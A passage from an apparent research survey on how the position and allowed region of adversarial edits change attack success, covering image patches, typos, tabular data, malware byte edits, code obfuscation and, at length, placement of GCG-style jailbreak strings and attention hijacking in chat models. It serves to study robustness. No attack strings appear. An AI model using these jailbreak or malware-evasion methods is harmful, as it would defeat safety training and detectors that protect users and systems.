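Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that attackers can place patches at random with little loss of effectiveness. Patches did slightly better on the most salient part of each image, meaning the part with the most influence on the model's score for the correct label, than at random locations, but Fendley and colleagues judged the gain not statistically significant.

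They optimised their patches directly on the ResNet-50 they attacked, for 100 target labels, and counted an attack as successful only when the model gave the target label. They trained some patches at the most salient location in each image, some at the least salient, and some at random locations. They then tested each group at all three kinds of location.

For the 15 target labels that worked best, location indeed made almost no difference: patches trained at random locations succeeded 96% of the time at salient spots and 95% at random ones. These patches had almost no room to improve. The weaker ones depended more on location:

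| Where the patch was trained | Target labels | Most salient spot | Random spot | Least salient spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Middle 15 | 90% | 84% | 77% |
| Random | Weakest 15 | 43% | 35% | 24% |
| Least salient | Middle 15 | 73% | 65% | 89% |
| Least salient | Weakest 15 | 26% | 19% | 50% |

The claim that the gain was not significant seems too strong for the middle group. Given how much success rates varied among its 15 labels, the gap between 84% and 90% is more than three standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce. This is a rough calculation that treats the labels as independent.

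The bottom two rows show that patches trained at the least salient spots did far better there than anywhere else. Among the weakest labels, they reached 50% there, slightly more than the 48% for patches both trained and tested at the most salient spots. So a location can look safe only because the tester used a patch trained for somewhere else. This may affect PatchMap too, because its grid extends closer to the edges of the image than the area where Pintor and colleagues trained their patches.

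The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. For patches trained at random locations, Fendley and colleagues found that choosing a salient spot instead of a random one added 1 to 8 points, depending on the target labels. In PatchMap, choosing a spot with the segmentation model added 7 points for the large "Plate" patch on the standard ResNet-50. Both found a modest benefit from one informed guess. PatchMap's much higher 84% comes from trying the whole grid on each image, which Fendley and colleagues never did.

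### Patches trained to work anywhere

An attacker who can't control the location can train the patch to work at many locations. Croce and colleagues used full access to a ResNet-50 to train 50 by 50 patches, pasting them at random positions on 200 training images. They tried each patch at 100 random locations on 500 new images. On average, the model gave the attacker's chosen label 95% of the time. A similar patch made for another network, VGG-16, succeeded almost 100% of the time on that network.

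This success rate is much higher than PatchMap's 39% at random locations, even though the patches were the same size and Croce and colleagues used a stricter definition of success. The comparison suggests that PatchMap's average was low mainly because its patches came from other models. When Croce and colleagues transferred their own patches between the two networks, the success rate fell to about 3% in one direction and zero in the other. Searching for a location can add little when a patch already works almost everywhere.

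Wang and Wang (2023), in *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch*, directly measured how well a patch works across locations. Their "position irrelevant rate" is the share of locations in one image at which a patch makes the model err. Averaged over images, it equals the average-position ASR, because the order of averaging doesn't matter. To make a patch less sensitive to location, their method repeatedly searches nearby locations for the one where the patch works worst and improves the patch there.

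With Wang and Wang's largest patches and loosest limit on the pattern, the rate was near 100% on VGG-16 and around 80% on three other networks. Smaller patches and tighter limits lowered the rate, though it still exceeded 40% in most settings. These conditions favoured the attacker, because Wang and Wang made a separate patch for each image with full access to the model, and their largest patches covered more of the image than PatchMap's. They also measured the rate on only 100 images.

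They also varied how far the method searched for bad locations during training. Searching only 5 pixels away produced patches with the lowest position irrelevant rates, but the ordinary ASR hardly changed with the search distance. Testing at one location per image would have missed this difference.

### Guided placement in 2025

The largest reported effect of location comes from Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*. They ran Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 to find the point in an image that most influenced the network's score for a given label. They put the patch there and compared this with putting it at the centre of the image or at random locations. They tested both convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50, and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small squares.

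With a 32 by 32 patch, about 2% of the image, the attack success rate on ResNet-50 was 98% at the highlighted spot and 5% at both the centre and random locations. On a vision transformer that classified traffic signs, the figures were 90% at the highlighted spot, 42% at the centre and 1% at random locations. On ViT-B/32, a transformer trained on ImageNet, however, the centre worked best, with 98% compared with 33% at the highlighted spot and 22% at random locations.

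These gaps probably overstate how much a good location helps. The paper's training procedure always puts the patch at the highlighted spot, and the paper describes no separate training for the other placements. If the same patches were used throughout, they were not trained for the random and central placements. Fendley and colleagues showed that such a mismatch between training and testing can lower the ASR by itself. A fair comparison would need a separate patch trained for each placement rule.

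The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the size of the effect. For 64 by 64 patches on ViT-B/16, another transformer, the main results give an ASR of 88% at random locations and 80% at the centre. An appendix gives 98% and almost 100% for what appears to be the same setup. The highlighted spot scores almost 100% in both the main results and the appendix, so its advantage over random placement is either about 12 points or about 2. These tests are weak evidence for any particular number until someone repeats them, but they show that researchers are now attacking transformers with guided patches as well.

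### Scattered pixels and borders

Some attacks can change only a patch, which is one connected block of pixels, and some can change only the image's border. Others can change pixels scattered across the image, or just one pixel anywhere in it, as in the one-pixel attack. Croce and colleagues tested all three types on the same two networks. The attacker could give the changed pixels any colour and make up to 10,000 queries per image, and any wrong label counted as a success.

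| What the attacker may change | Pixels changed | ASR on VGG-16 | ASR on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 50 pixels | 50 (0.1%) | 98% | 95% |
| One 20 × 20 square, anywhere | 400 (0.8%) | 88% | 80% |
| A border 2 pixels wide | 1,776 (3.5%) | 90% | 94% |

The attack that changed 50 scattered pixels did better than the one that changed a square with eight times as many. Both attacks could edit any part of the image, but the scattered attack could pick the most useful pixels one by one, while the square attack also had to include their neighbors. Raising the limit to 150 scattered pixels brought the attack success rate to 100% on both networks.

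The border attack has the smallest editable set and a fixed location, yet it beat the movable square by 2 points on VGG-16 and 14 on ResNet-50. It succeeded on every image when the attacker had full access to the model. The border contains more pixels than the square, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location. It does partly answer the question about hidden objects. A thin border leaves the middle of the picture untouched, so a classifier can fail even when the object is in plain view.

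For scattered pixels, the search method made a large difference. Croce and colleagues used random search, which swaps some of the chosen pixels for others and keeps the swap if the model's score moves in the attacker's favor. With 50 pixels on ResNet-50, random search produced a 96% error rate, compared with 81% for an attack that had more information because it used the model's internal gradients. Croce and colleagues attribute the gap to gradient methods working best on quantities that can change smoothly, whereas a pixel is either chosen or not.

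Random search also did better than an earlier attack on ABS, a handwritten-digit classifier designed to resist attacks. When allowed to change 12 pixels, the earlier attack produced a 31% error rate and random search produced 55%.

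## What changes when some words, table columns or file bytes cannot be edited?

An image remains valid whatever colour its pixels are, but edits can break text, tables and files. A misspelt word can become unreadable, a loan record can become inconsistent, and a program with one wrong byte may not start. Researchers who attack these systems therefore rule out some edits in advance. This leaves fewer editable positions and makes successful attacks harder to find. In several of the tests below, the difficulty of finding attacks mattered more than the loss of positions.

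The controlled comparisons date from 2018 to 2024, and most used models that are small by current standards. The comparisons are therefore better evidence of how restrictions on editing affect measured robustness than of how often today's systems fail.

### Typos that keep the first and last letters

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who may put one typo in every word of a sentence. A typo inserts, deletes or replaces one letter, or swaps two adjacent letters. The attacker cannot change the first or last letter of a word, a rule motivated by psychological research on how people read scrambled words.

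Their example, "the movie was miserable", has 431,842,320 variants under these rules. A word with n letters between its first and last has 25n + 26 spellings with one letter inserted, 25n with one replaced, n with one deleted and n − 1 with two adjacent letters swapped. Adding the original spelling gives 52n + 26, provided n is at least 1 and the word has no double letters. "The" and "was" therefore have 78 spellings each, "movie" has 182 and "miserable" has 390. Multiplying these four counts gives the total.

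The same arithmetic shows how much each rule matters:

| What the attacker may alter | Variants, including the original |
|---|---|
| Inner letters of at most one word | 725 |
| Inner letters of at most two words | 164,843 |
| Inner letters of all four words | 431,842,320 |
| Any letters of all four words | about 4.7 billion |

Keeping each word's first and last letters fixed restricts which positions the attacker can edit, while limiting how many words the attacker can change sets an L₀ budget. In this example, the word limit removes far more variants than the letter restriction.

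Jones and colleagues attacked BERT, an older text model from Google, on six tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. Its average accuracy fell from 86.2% on clean text to 6.6% when every word could contain a typo, even though the attack tried only a few spellings of each word.

They also built a defence that allows an exact count. It sorts words into groups that share typos and replaces each word with the most common member of its group before BERT reads the sentence, so many misspellings produce identical input. For about two-thirds of film reviews, every permitted variant led to the same encoded text, and most of the others had few enough encodings to test every one.

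With this defence, average accuracy fell from 76.1% on clean text to 71.3% when the attacker could alter only four words. It stayed at 71.3% when the attacker could alter five words or put a typo in every word, so the vast number of additional variants caused no further errors.

A weaker defence seems to depend more on how many words the attacker can edit. Pruthi and colleagues, who proposed a typo corrector in 2019, measured 75.0% accuracy on film reviews when one word could contain a typo. Jones and colleagues trained a version of it themselves and measured 53.2% when every word could. The two tests used different attacks, so the number of words may not explain the whole gap.

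A second experiment let the attacker put the inner letters of every word in any order. BERT's accuracy fell to 15.7%, while a defended version stayed at 81.4%, the same as on clean text. The defended version encoded each word using only its first letter, its last letter and which letters lay between them, and reordering the inner letters changes none of these. Its accuracy is therefore guaranteed against any such reordering, but not against other edits, such as changing a first letter.

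### Table columns

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes four kinds of rule for attacks on tabular data. Some columns are immutable, which puts them outside the set the attacker can edit. Values must stay within bounds and keep their type, such as a whole number or a category. Relations between columns must also hold, so changing one editable column may require changing another.

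The same team's benchmark, *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), applies these rules to real data. Its credit records have 47 input features, and the attacker can't edit the 19 that the lender controls. (The paper's overview lists 28 features for this dataset, which is 47 minus those 19, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.) In its network traffic data, which is used to detect infected computers, the attacker can edit 432 of 756 features but can't reduce the number of connections, and no packet may exceed 1,500 bytes. In its phishing data, a hostname can't be longer than the web address that contains it.

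Simonetto and colleagues attacked each model in two ways, once with a search that followed the rules and once with a search that ignored them. They started from rows that the model had correctly labelled as, for example, a loan to reject or a phishing address. They reported the accuracy that remained, which converts to an attack success rate (ASR) as the share of those correct answers that the attack flipped. These are some of the results for models without any special defence:

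| Data | Model | ASR, search ignores the rules | ASR, search follows the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | TabTransformer | 0% | 89% |
| Credit | RLN | 0% | 100% |
| Credit | STG | 0% | 19% |
| Network traffic | TabNet | 0% | 100% |
| Network traffic | STG | 0% | 0% |
| Phishing | RLN | 5% | 89% |
| Phishing | VIME | 42% | 46% |

Less freedom cannot help a true worst-case attacker. It appears to help here because Simonetto and colleagues counted any attack that ended in an invalid row as a failure, whichever search had produced it. A search that ignores the rules mostly produces loan records that contradict themselves, and these all count as failures. So the zeros in the credit rows show that the attack was unsuitable, and provide almost no information about the model.

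The error varies between models, so a reader can't correct for it by a fixed amount. On the phishing data, RLN kept 90% accuracy under the search that ignored the rules, the highest of five models. Under the search that followed the rules, it kept 11%, the second lowest. Across all the models trained in the ordinary way, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between accuracy under the two searches.

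Even an attack that follows the rules can miss adversarial examples if its search is weak. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, an earlier method that penalised broken rules left RLN's accuracy on credit data at 68.3%, the same as without an attack. The paper's new method cut it to 0.2%. Among other changes, it repairs each candidate row by recalculating any column that the other columns determine. On the network traffic data, even this method found no adversarial examples against TabNet. The benchmark's attack, which combines it with a genetic algorithm (a search that repeatedly mixes and mutates its best candidates), cut TabNet's accuracy from 96% to zero. The measured ASR therefore rose from 0% to 100% with no change to the editable set.

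These comparisons turn all the rules on or off together, so they can't show how much protection a lender gets from the immutable columns alone. Measuring that would take a test in which the search always follows the same relations and only the list of immutable columns changes.

### Bytes in a malware file

Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, compared appending bytes to the end of a Windows program file with editing the unused gaps between the file's sections. Neither changes the program's behaviour. They attacked two versions of MalConv, a neural network that classifies files as malicious or benign from their raw bytes. One was a public version trained on 900,000 files, and the other was their own, trained on 12.5 million. The tests used 400 malware files that the detector had caught.

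| Region | Bytes changed | ASR, public version | ASR, larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appended | 500 | 13% | 13% |
| Appended | 2,000 | 18% | 30% |
| Appended | 5,000 | 26% | 52% |
| Appended | 10,000 | 33% | 71% |
| Gaps | 291 on average | 15% | – |
| Gaps | 1,117 on average | – | 28% |

Changing bytes in the gaps was more effective than appending the same number. On the larger version, changing about 1,000 bytes in the gaps succeeded 27% of the time, compared with about 20% for appending. But the gaps held only about 2,000 bytes per file, and an attacker can append many more, so appending is more dangerous when the attacker can add a large number of bytes.

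The way MalConv processes a file explains both results. It divides the file into 500-byte blocks, checks each block for 128 features, and keeps only the strongest match for each feature in the whole file. Bytes in a gap share a block with original content that may already affect the classification. Appended bytes fill separate blocks, but with enough of them, their matches replace those from the original program. Appending random bytes never worked, so the effect doesn't come from the file's length.

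MalConv reads only the first 2 MB of a file, so bytes appended beyond that point cannot affect its output. In a sample of 200 malware files, Suciu and colleagues found that 13% were larger than 2 MB, which means that appending bytes to them could not succeed as an attack. They measured success rates only on files smaller than 990,000 bytes, all of which left room for appended bytes within the window. If the 71% success rate held for every file that fits in the window, the rate over all files would be about 62%. A detector with a longer window would read more of the original program, but it would also read appended bytes in some files where MalConv ignores them.

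Editing the file header, which describes how the rest of the file is organised, appears to be a very effective way to evade detection. According to *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021), Demetrio and colleagues found that MalConv separated malicious from harmless files largely by their header bytes, and could evade it by modifying only a few bytes. *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023) also describes an attack confined to part of the header that evaded MalConv "with high probability". Neither paper gives an evasion rate for these attacks that can be compared with the figures for gaps and appended bytes.

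Later results show that an attack's success depends on more than which bytes it can edit and how many. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) tested an attack that used both appended bytes and gaps. With 10,000 bytes, it reduced an undefended MalConv's detection accuracy from 94.2% to 85.0%, an ASR of roughly 10%. Suciu and colleagues had reached ASRs of 33% and 71% with 10,000 appended bytes alone. The 2024 attack had a lower success rate despite having more positions to edit, but the training data and search method also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that the gaps were useless.

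The same test included a smoothed version of MalConv, which still detected 95.8% of the attacked files. Its certified accuracy, the share of files for which a proof rules out any successful attack of the kind it covers, was 95.4%. Unlike a measured ASR, this figure can't be worsened by a better search method, as long as the attacker stays within the positions and sizes the proof covers.

### Are the rules too loose or too tight?

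As critics often point out, robustness tests overstate the true worst-case risk when they let the attacker change things no real attacker could. But the measured figures for tables understated it, because invalid rows counted as failed attacks. An unrealistic editable set inflates the ASR only if the tester also counts impossible inputs as successes. A reader therefore needs to know both what the search could change and which results the tester discarded.

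Sometimes letting the attacker edit more words makes no difference. On the model that Jones and colleagues defended, an attacker limited to four words did just as much damage as one who could put a typo in every word. So although a sentence with a typo in every word would look odd to any reader, allowing such sentences did not exaggerate the damage measured on that model.

A few tests have a more basic problem because no plausible attacker could edit the inputs they treat as editable. One of the five datasets in *TabularBench* contains medical measurements from intensive-care patients, and the model predicts who will survive. Somebody with write access to hospital records could alter these values, but a patient can't choose their own blood results. The ASR on this dataset measures the model's sensitivity to its inputs much better than it measures a real threat.

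The opposite complaint, that testers forbid edits attackers are free to make, has considerable merit. A spammer can change the first letter of a word, type a digit in place of a letter or split a word in two, and will use any spelling that gets the message across. Testers leave a word's first and last letters unchanged as a proxy for readability, not because attackers can't change them.

Locking columns can be too strict. The applicant cannot directly edit the 19 features that the lender controls, but if the lender calculates any of them from what the applicant reports, such as income, a false report would change those features too. A test that holds them fixed would miss this indirect influence and would use records that the real system could never produce.

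In malware research, the set of positions known to be editable has grown over time. Early attacks on MalConv mostly appended bytes, and others used existing gaps in the file. *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* describes a later framework that can also create new space inside the file. Windows had always allowed such edits, but researchers had not tried them.

The second complaint seems more serious for rules about meaning or function. A tester can check the system's permissions to see who can write to a column, but the set of edits known to leave a program working or a sentence readable depends partly on which edits the tester has thought of. An ASR measured under such a rule is therefore a lower bound, and a new type of edit can raise it without any change to the model.

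### Choosing the site and choosing the change in program code

Program code lets researchers separate where an attacker edits from what the attacker puts there. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, for a model that predicts a function's name from its body. The attacker may rename variables or insert statements that don't affect what the program does. Each place where such an edit could go is called a site, so a function with two variables and three possible insertion points has five sites.

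The budget was the number of sites the attacker could edit. Srikant and colleagues compared an earlier attack, which picked its sites at random and then optimised the edits, with their own, which optimised both. In one comparison they kept the earlier method for choosing the edits, so that only the choice of site differed. These are their results on 2,800 Python programs whose names the model had predicted correctly:

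| How the attack chose the site | How it chose the edit | ASR, one site | ASR, five sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | At random | 0% | 0% |
| At random | Optimised | 19.9% | 37.5% |
| Optimised | Optimised by the same method | 23.2% | 43.5% |
| Optimised | Optimised by a better search | 30.3% | 51.7% |

Choosing the site added 3.3 percentage points with one site and 6.0 with five. Improving the search for the edit then added more, 7.1 and 8.2 points respectively. The number of sites mattered more than either, since even the best attack on one site did worse than the earlier attack on five sites picked at random.

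A random site gives something close to an average-position ASR, and a site optimised for each program approaches the any-position ASR. The gap between these two ASRs may be larger than 3.3 points, because the optimiser doesn't try every site and can miss the best one. Srikant and colleagues define ASR as the share of correctly predicted function-name tokens that become wrong after the attack, so it isn't comparable with a share of inputs, such as the figures for malware files.

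The editable set here is probably somewhat too large. Srikant and colleagues treat renaming a function's parameters or an object's fields as harmless. In a larger project, other files may refer to those names, and renaming them in only one file would break the program. An attacker who can write to only one file would therefore have fewer safe sites than the test allowed.

They also retrained the model on examples from their strongest attack and repeated the test with one site. The ASR fell to 12.7% for random sites and 13.0% for optimised ones. Optimising the site therefore added only 0.3 points, compared with 3.3 against the original model. When they retrained the model on the earlier attack instead, which uses random sites, the figures were 18.0% and 18.9%. A test that used only random sites would therefore have understated the risk for the original model but been nearly accurate for the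 model retrained on the strongest attack.

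## Does it matter where adversarial text sits in a jailbreak prompt?

A user who attacks a chatbot controls their whole message, so they can put adversarial text before the harmful request, after it or between its words. Researchers have mostly tested text placed after the request. In the best-known automated jailbreaks, a program searches for a string of tokens that makes the model more likely to agree, as in the attack on Gemma-7B by Andriushchenko and colleagues. The original method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG; Zou et al., 2023), uses the model's parameters to guide the search and puts the string, which is usually meaningless to a human reader, after the request. Later versions mostly kept that placement, so their published figures are fixed-position attack success rates (ASRs).

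Two papers from 2026 directly tested the convention of putting adversarial text at the end. Both found that other positions often work better, but the effect of position ranged from nothing to about 50 percentage points, and some of the most striking figures are weaker evidence than they seem.

### Before or after the request

In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) attacked five open-weight models of about 7 billion parameters each, using 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used benchmark. For each request, they searched for one string to go before it and another to go after it, then tried each string in both positions. GPT-4 judged the answers and counted one as a success only if it carried out the request in full.

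| Model | String made for the front: at the front | Same string: front or end | String made for the end: at the end | Same string: front or end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 61% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama 2-7B | 35% | 36% | 40% | 41% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 99% | 91% | 97% |

The "front or end" columns are any-position ASRs over two placements.

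Neither position gives the higher figure on every model. On Qwen, a tester who followed the convention would have reported 45%, while a search at the front reached 60%. On Mistral, the conventional position gave a figure 23 points higher than the front. If the tests are treated as independent samples, the Mistral gap is more than four standard errors, but the Qwen gap is only about two.

Most of the rise from 83% to 99% on Vicuna, which looks like the best evidence for trying both places, could come from making a second attempt. By the limit derived earlier, two independent attempts that each succeed 83% of the time can reach about 97%. The measured 99% is two percentage points higher, and no other figure in the table exceeds its limit.

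Eddoubi and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, where repeating the same prompt changes almost nothing, so the extra successes come from moving the string. But an attacker with a second attempt could also run a new search or sample at a higher temperature. The table provides no evidence that moving the string works better than those alternatives.

### Strings made on a different model

The transfer tests are more convincing. Eddoubi and colleagues also tried each string on the four models that its search had not used, which is how an attacker without access to the target's parameters would work. These are the results on Vicuna for strings made to go at the end:

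| Model used in the search | ASR at the end | ASR at front or end | Most that two independent attempts could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 25% | 61% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 52% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | 19% | 63% | 34% |
| Llama 2-7B | 24% | 73% | 42% |

All four any-position figures are far above what retrying could give. The strings from Llama 2 succeeded on 24 requests at the end and on 73 in at least one of the two places. They therefore succeeded on 49 requests only at the front, so the ASR at the front must be between 49% and 73%. An attacker who always put these strings at the front would succeed at least twice as often as one who always put them at the end.

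The content of the strings seems to have mattered less than their position. Strings made for the front succeeded there on 48% to 54% of requests, whichever of the four models they came from. Vicuna might comply about half the time when almost any odd text comes before the request, or even when nothing does. Eddoubi and colleagues don't report testing a random string or the request alone, either of which would help settle this.

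The large effect is also mostly confined to Vicuna. On Mistral, trying the second place raised the ASR by up to 15 points but never above the limit for two attempts. On Qwen and Llama 2, strings from other models succeeded on at most 5% of requests even with both places available. The only other gain that exceeded the limit by more than a point was on DeepSeek, where the ASR of strings from Mistral rose from 3% to 12%.

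### Every gap in the request

In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested positions inside the request as well as at its two ends. A request of 14 tokens has 15 gaps where text can go, including one at each end. For each of 50 AdvBench requests, they ran a short, separate search at every gap against Llama 2-7B, always with five added tokens. They ranked the gaps by loss, which measures how unlikely the model is to produce the agreeing opening that the attack aims for. The gap with the lowest loss varied from request to request and was never the one after the last token.

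The end ranked first on none of the 50 requests, but it would rarely rank first even by chance, because it is only one gap among many. If each request had 15 equally good gaps, the end would rank first on one request in 15, and the chance of it never ranking first in 50 requests would be (14/15)⁵⁰, or about 3%. The chance is 0.5% with 10 gaps per request and 13% with 25. The scan is therefore fairly good evidence that the end is worse than a typical gap, provided the requests are short.

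This result is much better evidence against the convention's implicit assumption that the end is the best place for adversarial text. If the end were the best gap for even one request in ten, the chance of never observing this would be only 0.5%.

The scan is weaker evidence of which gap is best. Jeong and colleagues picked the lowest loss from many brief searches, so part of the winner's advantage will be luck. They also measured loss rather than whether the attack succeeded. Andriushchenko and colleagues had already found that the two can diverge, when long strings got the model to comply but answer a different question. The risk of such answers is greater when text is inserted in the middle of a request, because it splits the request up. When Jeong and colleagues spread their tokens too evenly, the answers often went off topic.

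### Several gaps at once

Their full attack uses a single run of the model to estimate which gaps matter most, spreads the added tokens over several of them, and then searches as usual. They compared it with ordinary GCG on 50 requests. GPT-4 judged the answers, and a person then checked the ones it accepted. The first two columns of figures count only answers that passed both checks. The last column gives the results for the same attack as the first, before the manual check.

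| Model | String at the end | Tokens spread over chosen gaps | String at the end, GPT-4's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 52% | 80% | 66% |
| Llama 2-13B | 58% | 78% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 56% | 82% | 62% |
| Vicuna-7B | 80% | 86% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 86% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 68% | 98% |

The gain on the Llama models is reliable. Jeong and colleagues repeated one comparison, apparently the one on Llama 2-7B, from five random starting points. The ordinary attack's ASR ranged from 44% to 68% and the spread-out attack's from 70% to 86%, with a gain of at least 18 points every time. They also added their placement method to four other search methods, and the ASR rose on all three Llama models with each.

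Both attacks got one search of the same maximum length, so extra attempts can't explain this gain. Over the five starting points, the ordinary attack averaged 54%, so two independent searches with the adversarial text at the end could reach at most 79%. The spread-out attack averaged 81% with one search, so choosing the gaps helped at least as much as a second search would have.

The ordinary attack's results ranged over 24 points between runs that differed only in their random starting point. Chance in a particular search could therefore account for much of a 15-point gap between front and end, such as the one Eddoubi and colleagues measured on Qwen.

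The last column of the table suggests that placement appears to matter on Llama but not on Mistral or Qwen because of when the search stopped. The program stopped searching as soon as GPT-4 judged an answer harmful. On Qwen, this happened for 98% of requests with the string at the end, but the manual check accepted only 68%. For most of the rest, the search had stopped at a false success, so a better placement could hardly improve the result. On the Llama models, GPT-4 had not yet judged any answer harmful for about a third of the requests, so a better placement could still help.

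Another search method, GBDA, ran without this early stopping. With the new placement, its ASR rose from 14% to 34% on Qwen and from 10% to 18% on Vicuna, but only from 70% to 74% on Mistral. These results fit the explanation, although a single method on 50 requests can't confirm it. The zeros for GCG on Mistral and Qwen are therefore poor evidence that those models are equally vulnerable at every position.

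The comparison also changes two things at once. Ordinary GCG keeps its tokens together at the end, while the new attack chooses other gaps and breaks the string into pieces, which also helped against several defences that look for one block of odd text. Jeong and colleagues ran the obvious control, scattering the same number of tokens over random gaps, in a preliminary study, but they describe how the loss fell and give no ASR. So we can't tell from their results how much of the rise from 52% to 80% came from choosing good gaps and how much from spreading the tokens out.

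In a smaller test without search, Jeong and colleagues added 20 random tokens to requests for Llama 2-7B, either all at the end or spread over the gaps their method picked. The model's most likely first word changed in 6% of trials with the tokens at the end and in 30% with the tokens spread out. So the chosen gaps have more influence on the output, but the test doesn't show whether the model became more likely to comply.

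### Moving the request

In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) moved the harmful request rather than adversarial text, placing it at different points in about 20,000 tokens of innocuous text on a related topic. On Llama 3.1-8B, the attack success rate fell steadily as the request moved from the start of the text to the end. A browsing agent built on GPT-4o was also easier to attack when the request was at the start, for every type of attack they tried.

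On Qwen2.5-7B, the position that looks most dangerous depends on whether the tester counts refusals or harmful answers. The model refused least often when the request sat a quarter to halfway through the text, but it also produced the fewest harmful answers there, apparently because it lost track of the request.

Shah and colleagues recommend that developers put the user's request at the end of the prompt. This can help when the long text comes from the developer or from a document that the system loads, because the developer then controls the order. It does not protect against a user who writes both the request and the long text in a single message, since that user can put them in any order.

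They do not settle on one explanation for the effect. They suggest in one place that models pay more attention to the start of a long text, and in another that models give more weight to the text nearest the answer. They also suggest that safety training mostly shows models a harmful request with a refusal directly after it, so a request far from the answer looks unfamiliar. This last explanation might also apply to strings at the end, which separate the request from the answer too, though by far fewer tokens.

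### Attention to the added text

Most explanations of why placement matters involve attention, the mechanism by which each token in a language model takes in information from earlier ones. The model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one, so text that draws more attention leaves less for the rest. The most important tokens in these explanations are a few fixed ones that the chat software inserts between the user's message and the answer to mark where the model's turn begins. The model starts its answer from these tokens.

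The proposal is that a successful string draws the attention of these marker tokens, so that the harmful request has little influence on how the answer starts. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) gives early evidence for this. It identified the parts of a model that contribute most to refusals and found that they normally attend to the harmful request. When an adversarial string was added at the end, their attention shifted to the string. A random string did not have the same effect.

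Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using 1,200 strings they made on it and 1,000 jailbreaks that had worked. When they blocked the flow of information from the string to the marker tokens, almost all of the jailbreaks failed. Blocking the flow from the string to other parts of the text stopped them only occasionally.

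The adversarial string does more than make the answer start agreeably. Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the test with an agreeable opening already prefilled, and for most strings the same block still stopped over 60% of the jailbreaks. In a reverse test, they took 300 pairs of prompts, each pair making the same request, and copied what attention had delivered to the marker tokens from a successful attack into a failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

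The strength of the capture also correlates moderately with how widely a string works (rank correlation 0.55 across 350 strings). When Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened the strongest 1% of connections from the user's message to the marker tokens, the ASR on a set of difficult prompts fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on a small Qwen2.5 model, and 24% on Llama 3.1-8B.

These results all concern strings placed at the end. Jeong and colleagues extended the idea to other gaps and found that the search tended to reach a lower loss where the added tokens drew more attention from the marker tokens. For most requests, the attention a gap drew before the search correlated with the attention it drew afterwards, with correlations between 0.4 and 0.9. This suggests that position matters, not only the tokens the search finds. But the added tokens drew only about 6% more attention on average with Jeong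 and colleagues' placement than with ordinary GCG, so attention probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

Eddoubi and colleagues found, however, that in successful attacks with the string at the front, most layers of the model attended more to the request than to the string. The string received more attention in the early layers but little in the late ones, where earlier studies had looked. The pattern was similar in all five models. A monitor that checks for unusual attention in the late layers could therefore catch strings at the end but miss successful ones at the front.

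The two findings may be compatible. Ben-Tov and colleagues traced what reached the marker tokens before the answer, while Eddoubi and colleagues averaged the attention from the words of the answer. Order also matters, because each token can take in only what comes before it. As *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) points out, text after a request can't change how the model represents the request internally, but it can change the state from which the answer begins. Text in front can change both. So a string in front might distort the model's representation of the request early, and the late layers would then attend to that distorted representation.

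That explanation is a guess, but a blocking experiment like the one on Gemma 2 could test it. If it is right, an attack that puts the string at the front of the prompt should fail when the link from the string to the request is blocked.

Reducing a model's attention to its system prompt is not enough to jailbreak it. In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) placed text before the request that cut Gemma 2 9B's attention to its system prompt by 46% in the layers they targeted. The attack success rate was only 1%, compared with 36% for the same attack on Mistral-7B.

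### Larger and newer models

Nearly all of these placement results come from small open-weight models released in 2023 and 2024, and few come from larger commercial models. Jeong and colleagues developed one set of strings and positions on Vicuna and tested it on other companies' models with 388 requests. Replacing an ordinary string at the end of the prompt with this set raised the ASR from 3% to 51% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only from 0% to 2% on GPT-4o and from 0% to 4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They describe this as strong transfer, but that is fair only for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the three. These figures also come only from the automated judge, which overcounted by up to 30 points in the main experiment.

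*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) suggests that this type of attack often fails on larger models, at least in its usual position at the end of the prompt. The paper tested a single string there, made to work on many requests. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the answers averaged 0.28 on Llama 3.1-8B but 0.05 or less on the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The Qwen models agreed to help but then wrote about something unrelated, such as fitness tips.

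*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested adversarial strings as part of prompt injections against agents. Strings generated on Qwen3-4B, a small model, succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

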